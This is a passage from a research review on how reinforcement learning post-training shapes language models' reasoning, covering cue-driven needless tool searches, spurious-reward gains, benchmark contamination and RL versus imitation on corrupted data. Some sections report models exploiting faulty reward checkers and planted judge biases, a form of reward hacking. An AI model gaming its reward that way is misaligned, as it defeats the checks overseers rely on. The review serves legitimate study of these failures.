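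With the WEB_INDEX tag, needless searches on GSM8K rose by 39.2 percentage points, while accuracy fell by only 1.4. Checking only the final answers would have given almost no sign that the model had learned a shortcut.

Neither the tag nor RL alone produced this habit. Before RL, the model searched on at most 0.4% of the mathematics problems, tagged or not. After RL on untagged questions, adding a tag at test time raised the search rate by less than 2 percentage points.

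The accuracy figures are less reliable than the search rates. Each condition had a single training run, and accuracy on untagged GSM8K problems varied from 84.4% to 93.4% across the three tagged runs. The answer-format instruction also seems to have reduced accuracy in some way besides causing more searches. It lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 11.8 points but raised the search rate by only 9.5 points, so the extra searches could not explain the whole drop even if each one had turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

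### Why reward taught the model to follow the tag

Searching was very useful on the factual questions, where RL without tags raised accuracy from 25.4% to 55.2%. When every factual training question carries a tag, a model that searches because the question is factual and one that searches because of the tag make the same searches and get the same reward. In this sense, the training data were all agreement items. GRPO made searching more likely after such prompts, and the tag was their most consistent feature.

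Yang and colleagues also varied how closely the answer-format tag was associated with factual questions. When all the tagged training questions were factual, the tag raised searching on DeepMath by 21.7 points. The effect was 12.1 points when 90% were factual and 11.7 points at 80%, but it vanished at 70%. In the calculation by Qiu and colleagues, a cue's initial strength was proportional to how far its reliability exceeded 50%, so 40% of the effect, or about 9 points, should have remained at 70%. There may be a real threshold, as Yang and colleagues suggest, but its position is uncertain because there was only one run at each level.

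An earlier experiment showed that counterexamples can weaken a cue in RL. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue film reviews. They rewarded it for positive text if the prompt had a target feature and for negative text otherwise. In one version, the target feature was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the cue was the word "review" in front of the rating. They measured how easily a simple classifier could detect each feature in GPT-2's activations.

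When the cue and the target feature always occurred together in training, GPT-2 tended to rely on the target feature if it was easy to detect relative to the cue. Otherwise it needed counterexamples, which are prompts with the cue but without the target feature. In three versions of the task with progressively harder target features, the model did well on counterexamples only when they made up at least 1%, 5% and 50% of the training prompts, respectively. These results exclude runs in which RL failed to produce a good policy even on prompts with neither feature.

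### Tags that had no effect

Yang and colleagues expected the same effect with Python. They added tags that suggest programming, such as the word "CODE" or a Python notebook header, to the mathematics problems and counted needless Python calls on factual questions. These tags had little effect. They then put the programming tags on factual questions and the search tags on mathematics problems. The table gives the range of changes in needless tool calls when they added the tag at test time.

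| Training questions with the tag | Tag suggests searching | Tag suggests programming |
|---|---|---|
| Factual (search) | +7.7 to +39.2 points | 0.0 to +3.5 points |
| Mathematics (Python) | −1.2 to +2.2 points | −0.3 to +5.2 points |

Even the 5.2-point increase is probably not a learned shortcut, because the same tag produced a 4.1-point increase in a model trained without it.

The tag's meaning clearly mattered, because "CODE" and "REFERENCE" are equally easy to detect, both being single words in brackets at the start of the prompt. Probably, pre-training had already linked the word "reference" with looking things up, and RL strengthened that link.

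Yang and colleagues attribute the programming tags' failure on mathematics to what the model learned during RL. Its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual validation questions but stayed at 45–50% on DeepMath. They conclude that the model associates a cue with a tool only once it has learned to use that tool well, so a more capable model may be more prone to shortcuts.

This conclusion rests on only two tools, one that the model learned to use and one that it didn't, and they differ in other ways. The model may also have had less reason to call Python. If it could do a calculation in writing about as well as with Python, calling Python earned no extra reward for GRPO to associate with the tag. Under this explanation, the result depends on how strongly reward favours using a tool, regardless of how competent the model is.

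One could separate the two explanations by first training a model on untagged questions until its use of search stops improving, and then adding the tags. The shortcut should form quickly if it depends on competence, but should barely form if it depends on the push from reward, because most groups of answers would earn nearly equal rewards.

### A penalty for needless searches

Yang and colleagues also found a way to remove the effect. They had GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, judge whether each tool call was necessary, meaning that a competent model could not answer correctly without the tool. Each unnecessary call cost 0.5:

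total reward = reward for the answer − 0.5 × number of unnecessary calls

This gives GRPO a signal even when every answer in a group is correct. If four of eight correct answers include one needless search, those four get a reward of 0.5 and the others get 1, which gives them advantages of −1 and +1 respectively.

With this reward, the model searched on at most 0.3% of the mathematics problems, with or without the tag, and its accuracy was about the same or better. No mathematics problem in training had carried the tag, so the penalty cannot have directly taught the model to ignore the tag on mathematics. The effect must have come from training on other questions, perhaps because the penalty made the model less likely to search on any question. The researchers report results for this model only on mathematics, where never searching is ideal. Its search rate and accuracy on factual questions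 would show whether it had learned to search when necessary or had stopped searching altogether.

A judge can also become a source of new shortcuts. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty reward checkers and concluded that the damage depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can learn to trigger the error. In one of these studies, by Egashira and colleagues, a flaw in the reward for arithmetic problems gave credit to wrong answers that contained the word "python". The trained model solved 0.6% of the problems, compared with 85.6% under an accurate reward. When the flaw worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it. We would expect this from the odds rule, because the trigger then had too small an advantage over honest answers.

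Yang and colleagues saw no such exploitation of their judge, but they trained for only 30 updates. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, models took 68 to 478 updates to exploit biases that researchers had planted in a judge.

### Rewards that carry no information

In the tool experiment, rewarding correct answers also strengthened a shortcut. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found large gains from rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, under several rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

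| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The most common answer among the model's own earlier samples | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| The toss of a coin | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 points |

By contrast, Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed level or got worse under the random and incorrect rewards. Under every reward except the one for correct answers, even Qwen2.5-Math-7B changed by only −0.4 to +4.5 points on AIME 2025, whose questions were written after the model's training data ended.

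A wrong answer close to the right one can be a useful target, because much of the reasoning that leads to it may be sound. Shao and colleagues suggest this as one reason why rewarding incorrect answers helped. It cannot explain the effect of rewarding answers by coin toss. That effect must come from the training method or from the model's existing tendencies.

Shao and colleagues left the mechanism open in their first version. In a February 2026 revision, they attribute the gains to *clipping*, the limit that GRPO sets on how much an update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, one update can raise a token's probability from 80% to 96%, but only from 5% to 6%. They argue that under random rewards this asymmetry favours whatever the model already does most often.

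For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that was writing Python code as part of the solution, without being able to run it. It did so in 65% of its answers before RL, and in more than 90% after training with random rewards. Its answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. If those success rates had stayed fixed, a rise to 95% would have raised accuracy to

0.95 × 60.9% + 0.05 × 28.0% ≈ 59%

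This accounts for about 10 of the 21.4 points. The estimate is rough because the model may have chosen to write code on the easier problems.

Shao and colleagues also found direct evidence that writing code helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When they made the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy rose by 15.0 points without any training. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B by 19.4 points. So for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, code was a better way of working that the model did not always use, rather than a shortcut like the tags. Random rewards happened to favour code because it was common. When the researchers turned clipping off, random rewards no longer consistently increased code-writing or accuracy, although some runs improved by chance.

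Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this explanation. They calculate that under random rewards, the bias from clipping is too small to teach the model anything useful. In their analysis, clipping makes the model's output less varied, which may or may not improve the model's accuracy. They also found gains from random rewards in QwQ and Llama models, although Shao and colleagues had mostly seen none in Llama. They cite Oertell and colleagues, who found that random rewards did not reliably help and attribute the reported gains to details of the training method and the evaluation. Clay and colleagues trained an OLMo 3 model on random rewards, and it got much worse.

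### Recalled answers

The gains could also come from memory. A model that has seen a test problem and its solution in pre-training can recognise the wording and recall the answer. This is a shortcut because it fails when the numbers change. On the original benchmark, recall and genuine problem-solving give the same answer to every problem, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish them.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for such memories by giving models only the beginning of each problem. One MATH-500 problem starts "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed the question, which asks how many such *n* make 2²⁴ a perfect *n*th power, and gave the correct answer, 7.

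When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the problems word for word and answered 2% correctly. It had almost certainly seen much of MATH-500 in training.

To test whether this explains the effect of random rewards, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised. Rewards for correct answers steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly made the model worse. The researchers concluded that contamination, the presence of test problems in the training data, was the main cause of the gains on MATH-500.

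But their arithmetic problems differ from MATH-500 in other ways. They are long calculations with answers such as 8586.00036544592, and a habit that helps with competition problems may be useless on them. Shao and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could still solve familiar benchmark questions after they changed the numbers, which would be impossible if it had only memorised the answers. But when they told the same problem as a different story, it stopped writing code. Familiar wording may therefore prompt the model to use a particular method as well as to recall a stored answer.

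Part of the gain probably came from recovering accuracy lost to the prompt format, rather than from an improvement in mathematics of either kind. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat format, which wraps each question in standard text, greatly lowered the Qwen models' accuracy before RL. RL brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back roughly to the level it could reach without that format. Shao and colleagues also found that meaningless placeholder text in the prompt could raise the model's starting accuracy.

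### Looking for recall inside the network

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for evidence of recall in a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on such rewards. They measured *perplexity*, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. As training on incorrect rewards continued, perplexity fell for the correct answers to MATH-500 problems but rose for the full text of problem and answer. In Llama and OLMo, both measures rose. These results fit the idea that training made stored answers easier for Qwen to retrieve while damaging its general language ability.

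Yan and colleagues then tried to locate the retrieval by restoring parts of the trained network to their original weights. They focused on problems the model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. Restoring parts of layers 18 to 20 lowered accuracy on these MATH-500 problems from 98% to 86%, while restoring the same parts of layers 21 and 22 lowered it by 6 points. Accuracy on LiveMathBench did not change. They conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall of memorised answers and that later layers adapt to the resulting signal.

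These numbers are hard to interpret because of how the problems were selected. The trained model had got them right, so its score was likely to fall after almost any disturbance. The original model also scored 78% on the same MATH-500 problems, even though it had supposedly got them wrong. Many of the problems may be in this group because of chance differences between runs.

Restoring layers 18 to 20 had a larger effect on Minerva, the set with many physics problems, lowering accuracy from 88% to 72%. Yan and colleagues treat this set as contaminated too, but Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only 0.37% of its problems when given the first 60% of each. The model may have memorised solutions without the exact wording of the questions. If it didn't, these layers must do something besides recalling test answers.

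The most useful result comes from Yan and colleagues, who examined individual problems. They trained a probe to recognise signs of recall in layer 19, and halved the activity of 50 neurons in that layer whenever it detected them. Among 128 MATH-500 problems that the model had solved only after RL, the probe detected signs of recall in 79, and the intervention made 19 answers wrong. The probe detected no such signs in 130 problems from AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench. This is good evidence that some of the gains depended on a mechanism specific to familiar problems. The other 109 MATH-500 answers stayed correct, though halving the neurons' activity may have left some recall intact.

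### How well the model already fits the task

*Mirage or Method?* (2025) proposes more broadly that surprising RL results, such as gains from random rewards, depend on how well the model can already do the task, as measured by pass@k. In experiments on several models and tasks, ordinary RL worked under a wide range of conditions, but many of the surprising results appeared only when the starting model already had a high pass@k.

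This account can explain why the same model gave different results on MATH-500 and the new arithmetic problems, since a model can be strong on one and weak on the other. It can also explain the cases where code helped. However, memorised answers raise pass@k just as real ability does, so contamination could produce the same pattern. Testing the two explanations separately would require a task that the model is good at but cannot have memorised. If random rewards still helped on that task, contamination could not be the whole explanation.

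Gupta and Joshi consider the cause of these gains unresolved, because the competing studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. The explanations are also compatible, since random rewards could make a model's most common behaviour more frequent, and that behaviour could be recall on one problem and useful calculation on another.

Contamination also affects the MATH-500 results of Qin and colleagues. Their largest model derives from Qwen2.5-7B, which Wu and colleagues found could complete 21.2% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each. Some of the increase in precision after GRPO may therefore have come from more reliable recall. The risk is probably smaller for Qin and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model, since smaller models tend to memorise less. Repeating the measurements on problems written after the models' release would show how much recall contributed.

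## Reinforcement learning and imitation on flawed data

Training data can teach a model wrong steps as well as misleading cues. A solution may reach the right answer despite an invalid step, and a method that imitates solutions with correct answers will copy that step. GRPO also learns from wrong answers, so it might remove bad reasoning better than imitation does.

### A grammar with checkable steps

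Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small transformer on an artificial grammar in which a program can check every step. Each of the grammar's 20 symbols can expand into one to three different strings. No two symbols share an expansion, so each string contracts back to exactly one symbol. In pre-training, the model saw chains of random expansions and contractions, applied one at a time.

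In the RL task, the researchers expanded a single symbol several times, and the model had to contract the resulting word back to that symbol. It earned a reward if its answer had the right format and ended in the right symbol, even if some steps broke the rules of the grammar.

Suppose that b expands to dff, c to ae, and a to either bc or dc. The researchers' program sorts contractions into four classes:

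| Class | What the step does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive | Applies one rule | dff → b |
| Macro | Combines successive contractions | bae → a (by way of bc) |
| Parallel | Makes independent contractions at once | dffae → bc |
| Spurious | Follows from no combination of rules | dff → d |

Answers could have at most 256 tokens. At the easiest level, a solution made of primitive steps fits within this limit. At the second level it is one step too long, and each later level adds one more step. The harder problems therefore require compressed steps, whether valid or not.

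The researchers compared GRPO with *rejection fine-tuning* (RFT), which trains the model only on its own correct answers. RFT is a form of the filtering that the odds rule describes. Both methods sampled four answers to each prompt.

### How a wrong step survives in a right answer

Here are four invented answers to the prompt dffae, which came from the symbol a:

| Steps | Last symbol | GRPO advantage | RFT |
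|---|---|---|---|
| dff → b, ae → c, bc → a | Right | +1 | Keeps it |
| dff → d, ae → c, dc → a | Right | +1 | Keeps it |
| dff → d, dae → f | Wrong | −1 | Discards it |
| dff → d, dae → g | Wrong | −1 | Discards it |

RFT trains on the whole of both correct answers, so half of the solutions it imitates contain the invalid step dff → d. GRPO also rewards that step in the second answer, but penalises it in the last two. If *n* of *G* answers are correct, and the step occurs in k⁺ correct answers and k⁻ wrong ones, Abdulsalam and colleagues show that the direction of GRPO's update depends on

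k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n) = 1/2 − 2/2 = −1/2

The result is negative, so GRPO makes the step less likely.

This doesn't fully explain why GRPO should do better. The invalid step occurs in three quarters of the samples but only half of the correct ones, so imitating the correct ones could also make it rarer. In general, a step that is more common in wrong answers than in correct ones becomes rarer under either method. The researchers prove that RFT and ordinary RL update the model in the same direction when samples are unlimited and updates are very small.

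They attribute the difference to repeated training on small samples. If the model usually writes dff → d in only 5% of its answers and this group was an unlucky draw, RFT would push the rate up towards 50%, while GRPO would still push it down. RFT also trains the model on the invalid steps in groups where all four answers are correct, while GRPO gets no signal from those groups.

But GRPO doesn't check whether steps are valid. If the only correct answer in a group of four contains an invalid step that the others lack, that answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and the step becomes more likely. How often this happens depends on how easily an invalid step can lead to the right symbol. In the paper's main text, the prompt contains only the word, but in an appendix it also contains the target symbol. A model given the target could earn full reward by jumping straight to it, whereas a blind guess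 would be right about one time in 20.

### What GRPO and RFT learned

RFT improved faster at first but levelled off. GRPO kept improving, and its lead over RFT was largest on the hardest problems. GRPO's early successes consisted mostly of primitive steps, but macros became more common than primitive steps after about 12,500 iterations, and parallel steps increased later.

RFT also produced many compressed steps, but a high proportion of them remained spurious throughout training. Under GRPO, that proportion stayed low. The researchers plot both proportions as curves averaged over three runs but give no percentages, so the direction of the difference is clearer than its size.

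Before RL, the model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems at least once in 1,024 samples per problem, but none of the 32 at the two hardest levels. It failed in all of its roughly 33,000 attempts at those 32, so its average success rate on them was probably below 0.01%. After GRPO, it found solutions at these levels within 16 samples. GRPO therefore did more than select strategies, because the model before RL almost never produced a complete solution to select.

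However, macros emerged reliably only when the pre-training data contained long runs of successive contractions. A control model trained on about as many contractions overall, but with fewer in a row, developed far fewer macros.

### Boolean circuits and counting problems

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, a general language model, on Boolean circuits, which combine true-or-false inputs through gates. A primitive step removes one gate. Since B ⊕ B ("B or B, but not both") is always false, A ⊕ (B ⊕ B) reduces to A in two primitive steps or one macro. SFT taught the model primitive steps but none of the macros the researchers later analysed. GRPO then rewarded a correct final circuit, with a limit of 128 tokens per answer.

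At the four levels where primitive solutions exceed that limit, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits within 16 samples. A program checked each step with exact algebra and found no invalid steps in the correct answers. On 7 of 9 suitable circuits, the model also applied one macro that RL had never required. However, it never used a structurally different simplification, (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X, on the 11 circuits where that would have worked.

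The circuit test shows that GRPO can lead to compressed solutions that are also valid. It does not show that GRPO removed invalid steps, because the SFT examples were already valid. Nor does it show that imitation would have done worse, because the researchers did not try RFT on the circuits. Invalid steps also seldom lead to exactly the right circuit, so they were rarely rewarded.

*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared GRPO with RFT on a general language model, Qwen3-4B-Base. Each problem required computing a count, sum or similar result after applying several operations to a range of integers. GRPO's test accuracy was 8 to 11 points higher than RFT's, even though Chaudhry tuned only RFT. In one of these comparisons, three rounds of RFT with fresh samples closed about 30% of the gap.

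Chaudhry measured final answers, so the gap could have causes other than invalid steps. For example, RFT trained mostly on easy problems. About a third of the problems in the mixed training set were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 answers that RFT kept. Chaudhry also cites Xiong and colleagues, who found that imitating correct answers was competitive with GRPO when the samples always came from the current model.

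### RL after corrupted demonstrations

The invalid steps in the grammar study came from the model's own samples. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, instead put errors into the SFT demonstrations. They used OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, and the grade-school problems in GSM8K.

In one problem, six students have both brown eyes and black hair. Half of the brown-eyed students have black hair, and two thirds of the class have brown eyes. The correct solution calculates 6 × 2 = 12 and then 12 × 3/2 = 18. A program might corrupt it by replacing the division with multiplication, giving 12 × 3 × 2 = 72. The other kinds of error were miscalculating, inventing a number, using a number in the wrong place, and adding or leaving out a step. The program put the error in the first or last equation and carried its effects through the rest of the solution.

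The researchers also made versions with wrong working but the right final answer, and versions with correct working but a wrong answer. They varied the share of corrupted demonstrations from 10% to 100%, giving 360 corrupted training sets, and kept one clean set.

After SFT on clean demonstrations, the model solved 43.6% of the test problems in at least one of two attempts. With fully corrupted demonstrations, the average was 13.8%. GRPO on the original problems, with rewards for correct answers, then raised accuracy to about 60%, whatever share of the demonstrations had been corrupted. The worst model that started from corrupted demonstrations finished 1.83 points below the one that started from clean demonstrations.

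This is a large recovery in accuracy, but Misra and colleagues did not check the steps after RL. In a third of the corrupted training sets, the wrong working led to a wrong answer, so a model that copied it would get no reward. The demonstrations with wrong working and the right answer are a harder test, because GRPO fully rewards a model that imitates them successfully. Accuracy would be just as high if the model still did this after RL. The study therefore supports the word "unlearns" in its title for the answers, but not for the reasoning.

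GRPO also failed to bring these models up to the best accuracy reached with the same base model. After SFT on just eight short additions with nonsensical answers, such as 655 + 115 = 26, GRPO reached 69.3% accuracy, compared with 60.7% after SFT on clean GSM8K demonstrations and 35.0% without any SFT. Misra and colleagues suggest that the full demonstrations narrowed the range of solutions the model later explored. This is plausible, but GRPO reached only 60.9% after SFT on eight correct additions. Wrong sums are unlikely to teach the model more than correct ones, so accuracy probably varies by several points between runs.

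Other experiments show why the steps should be checked separately. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a model scored 38% after SFT on written reasoning, and RL raised this to about 71%. One RL method kept the reasoning coherent, while another gradually shortened it. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) reports that RL reduced errors in individual steps without necessarily making whole solutions valid. Rewarding the steps may help. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), the share of valid solutions on 45 test questions was highest, at 60%, when the steps determined 90% of the reward.

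### SFT, DPO and KTO with misleading features

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT with two methods that, like GRPO, use bad answers, but don't sample new answers during training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) takes single answers labelled good or bad, and makes good answers more likely and bad ones less likely.

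The researchers gave 10% or 90% of the training data a misleading feature, then tested on a wider range of problems. These are some of the accuracies, averaged over three Llama models with 3 to 70 billion weights:

| Task and feature | SFT, 10% → 90% | DPO, 10% → 90% | KTO, 10% → 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: certain common words in correct solutions | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
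| Mathematics: all answers between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Reading: answers only in the last 70% of the passage | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
| Reading: "no answer" as every preferred response | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that DPO and KTO can be relatively robust in mathematics, while SFT does better on reading. But most of these differences already existed at 10%, so they are weak evidence of how the methods respond to a misleading feature. The change from 10% to 90% is better evidence, and for the common words it was under 2 points with every method.

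That test could easily miss a learned habit, because a model can add "the" or "number" to a solution and still solve the problem. SFT also doesn't train on the rejected answers, so it can't learn that these words separate good answers from bad ones. The answer's position in a passage is a better test of a cue. On that test, SFT lost 12 points, while DPO and KTO barely changed.

SFT fell most steeply in the last row, where the models imitated "no answer", a narrow set of responses rather than a cue. The training settings may explain part of it. SFT made three passes through the data, while DPO made one at a learning rate about seven times lower, so SFT probably moved the models further from where they started. A fair comparison would train models with each method until they performed equally well on clean data, then add the misleading features.

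### Invalid steps and cues

The word "spurious" has two meanings in this research. In the grammar study, a spurious step is one that breaks the rules. Misra and colleagues put the same kind of flaw into two thirds of their corrupted training sets. Shuieh and colleagues use "spurious" for features, including cues, that accompany correct answers without making them correct.

A model can lose one of these flaws and keep the other. Yang and colleagues' model could search needlessly because of a tag and still calculate correctly, so a program that checked only its mathematics would find nothing wrong. A model that has learned to ignore every tag may still divide by the wrong number.

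GRPO's comparison of responses within a group can strengthen a spurious cue in the same way as a useful reasoning step. *Semifactual Credit-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that rewarding a correct answer may reinforce dependence on spurious features along with useful reasoning. It proposes changing the prompt in ways that should not affect the answer and penalising the tokens that prove unstable. The method outperformed GRPO on all the benchmarks in the study, but higher accuracy alone does not show that the model depends less on cues.

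The grammar task could measure both flaws in one model. Researchers could add to each pre-training example a meaningless token that usually accompanied one particular contraction, then randomize the token during RL. They could then count spurious steps to see whether GRPO had removed invalid reasoning, and swap the token in otherwise identical prompts to see whether it still influenced which valid step the model chose.
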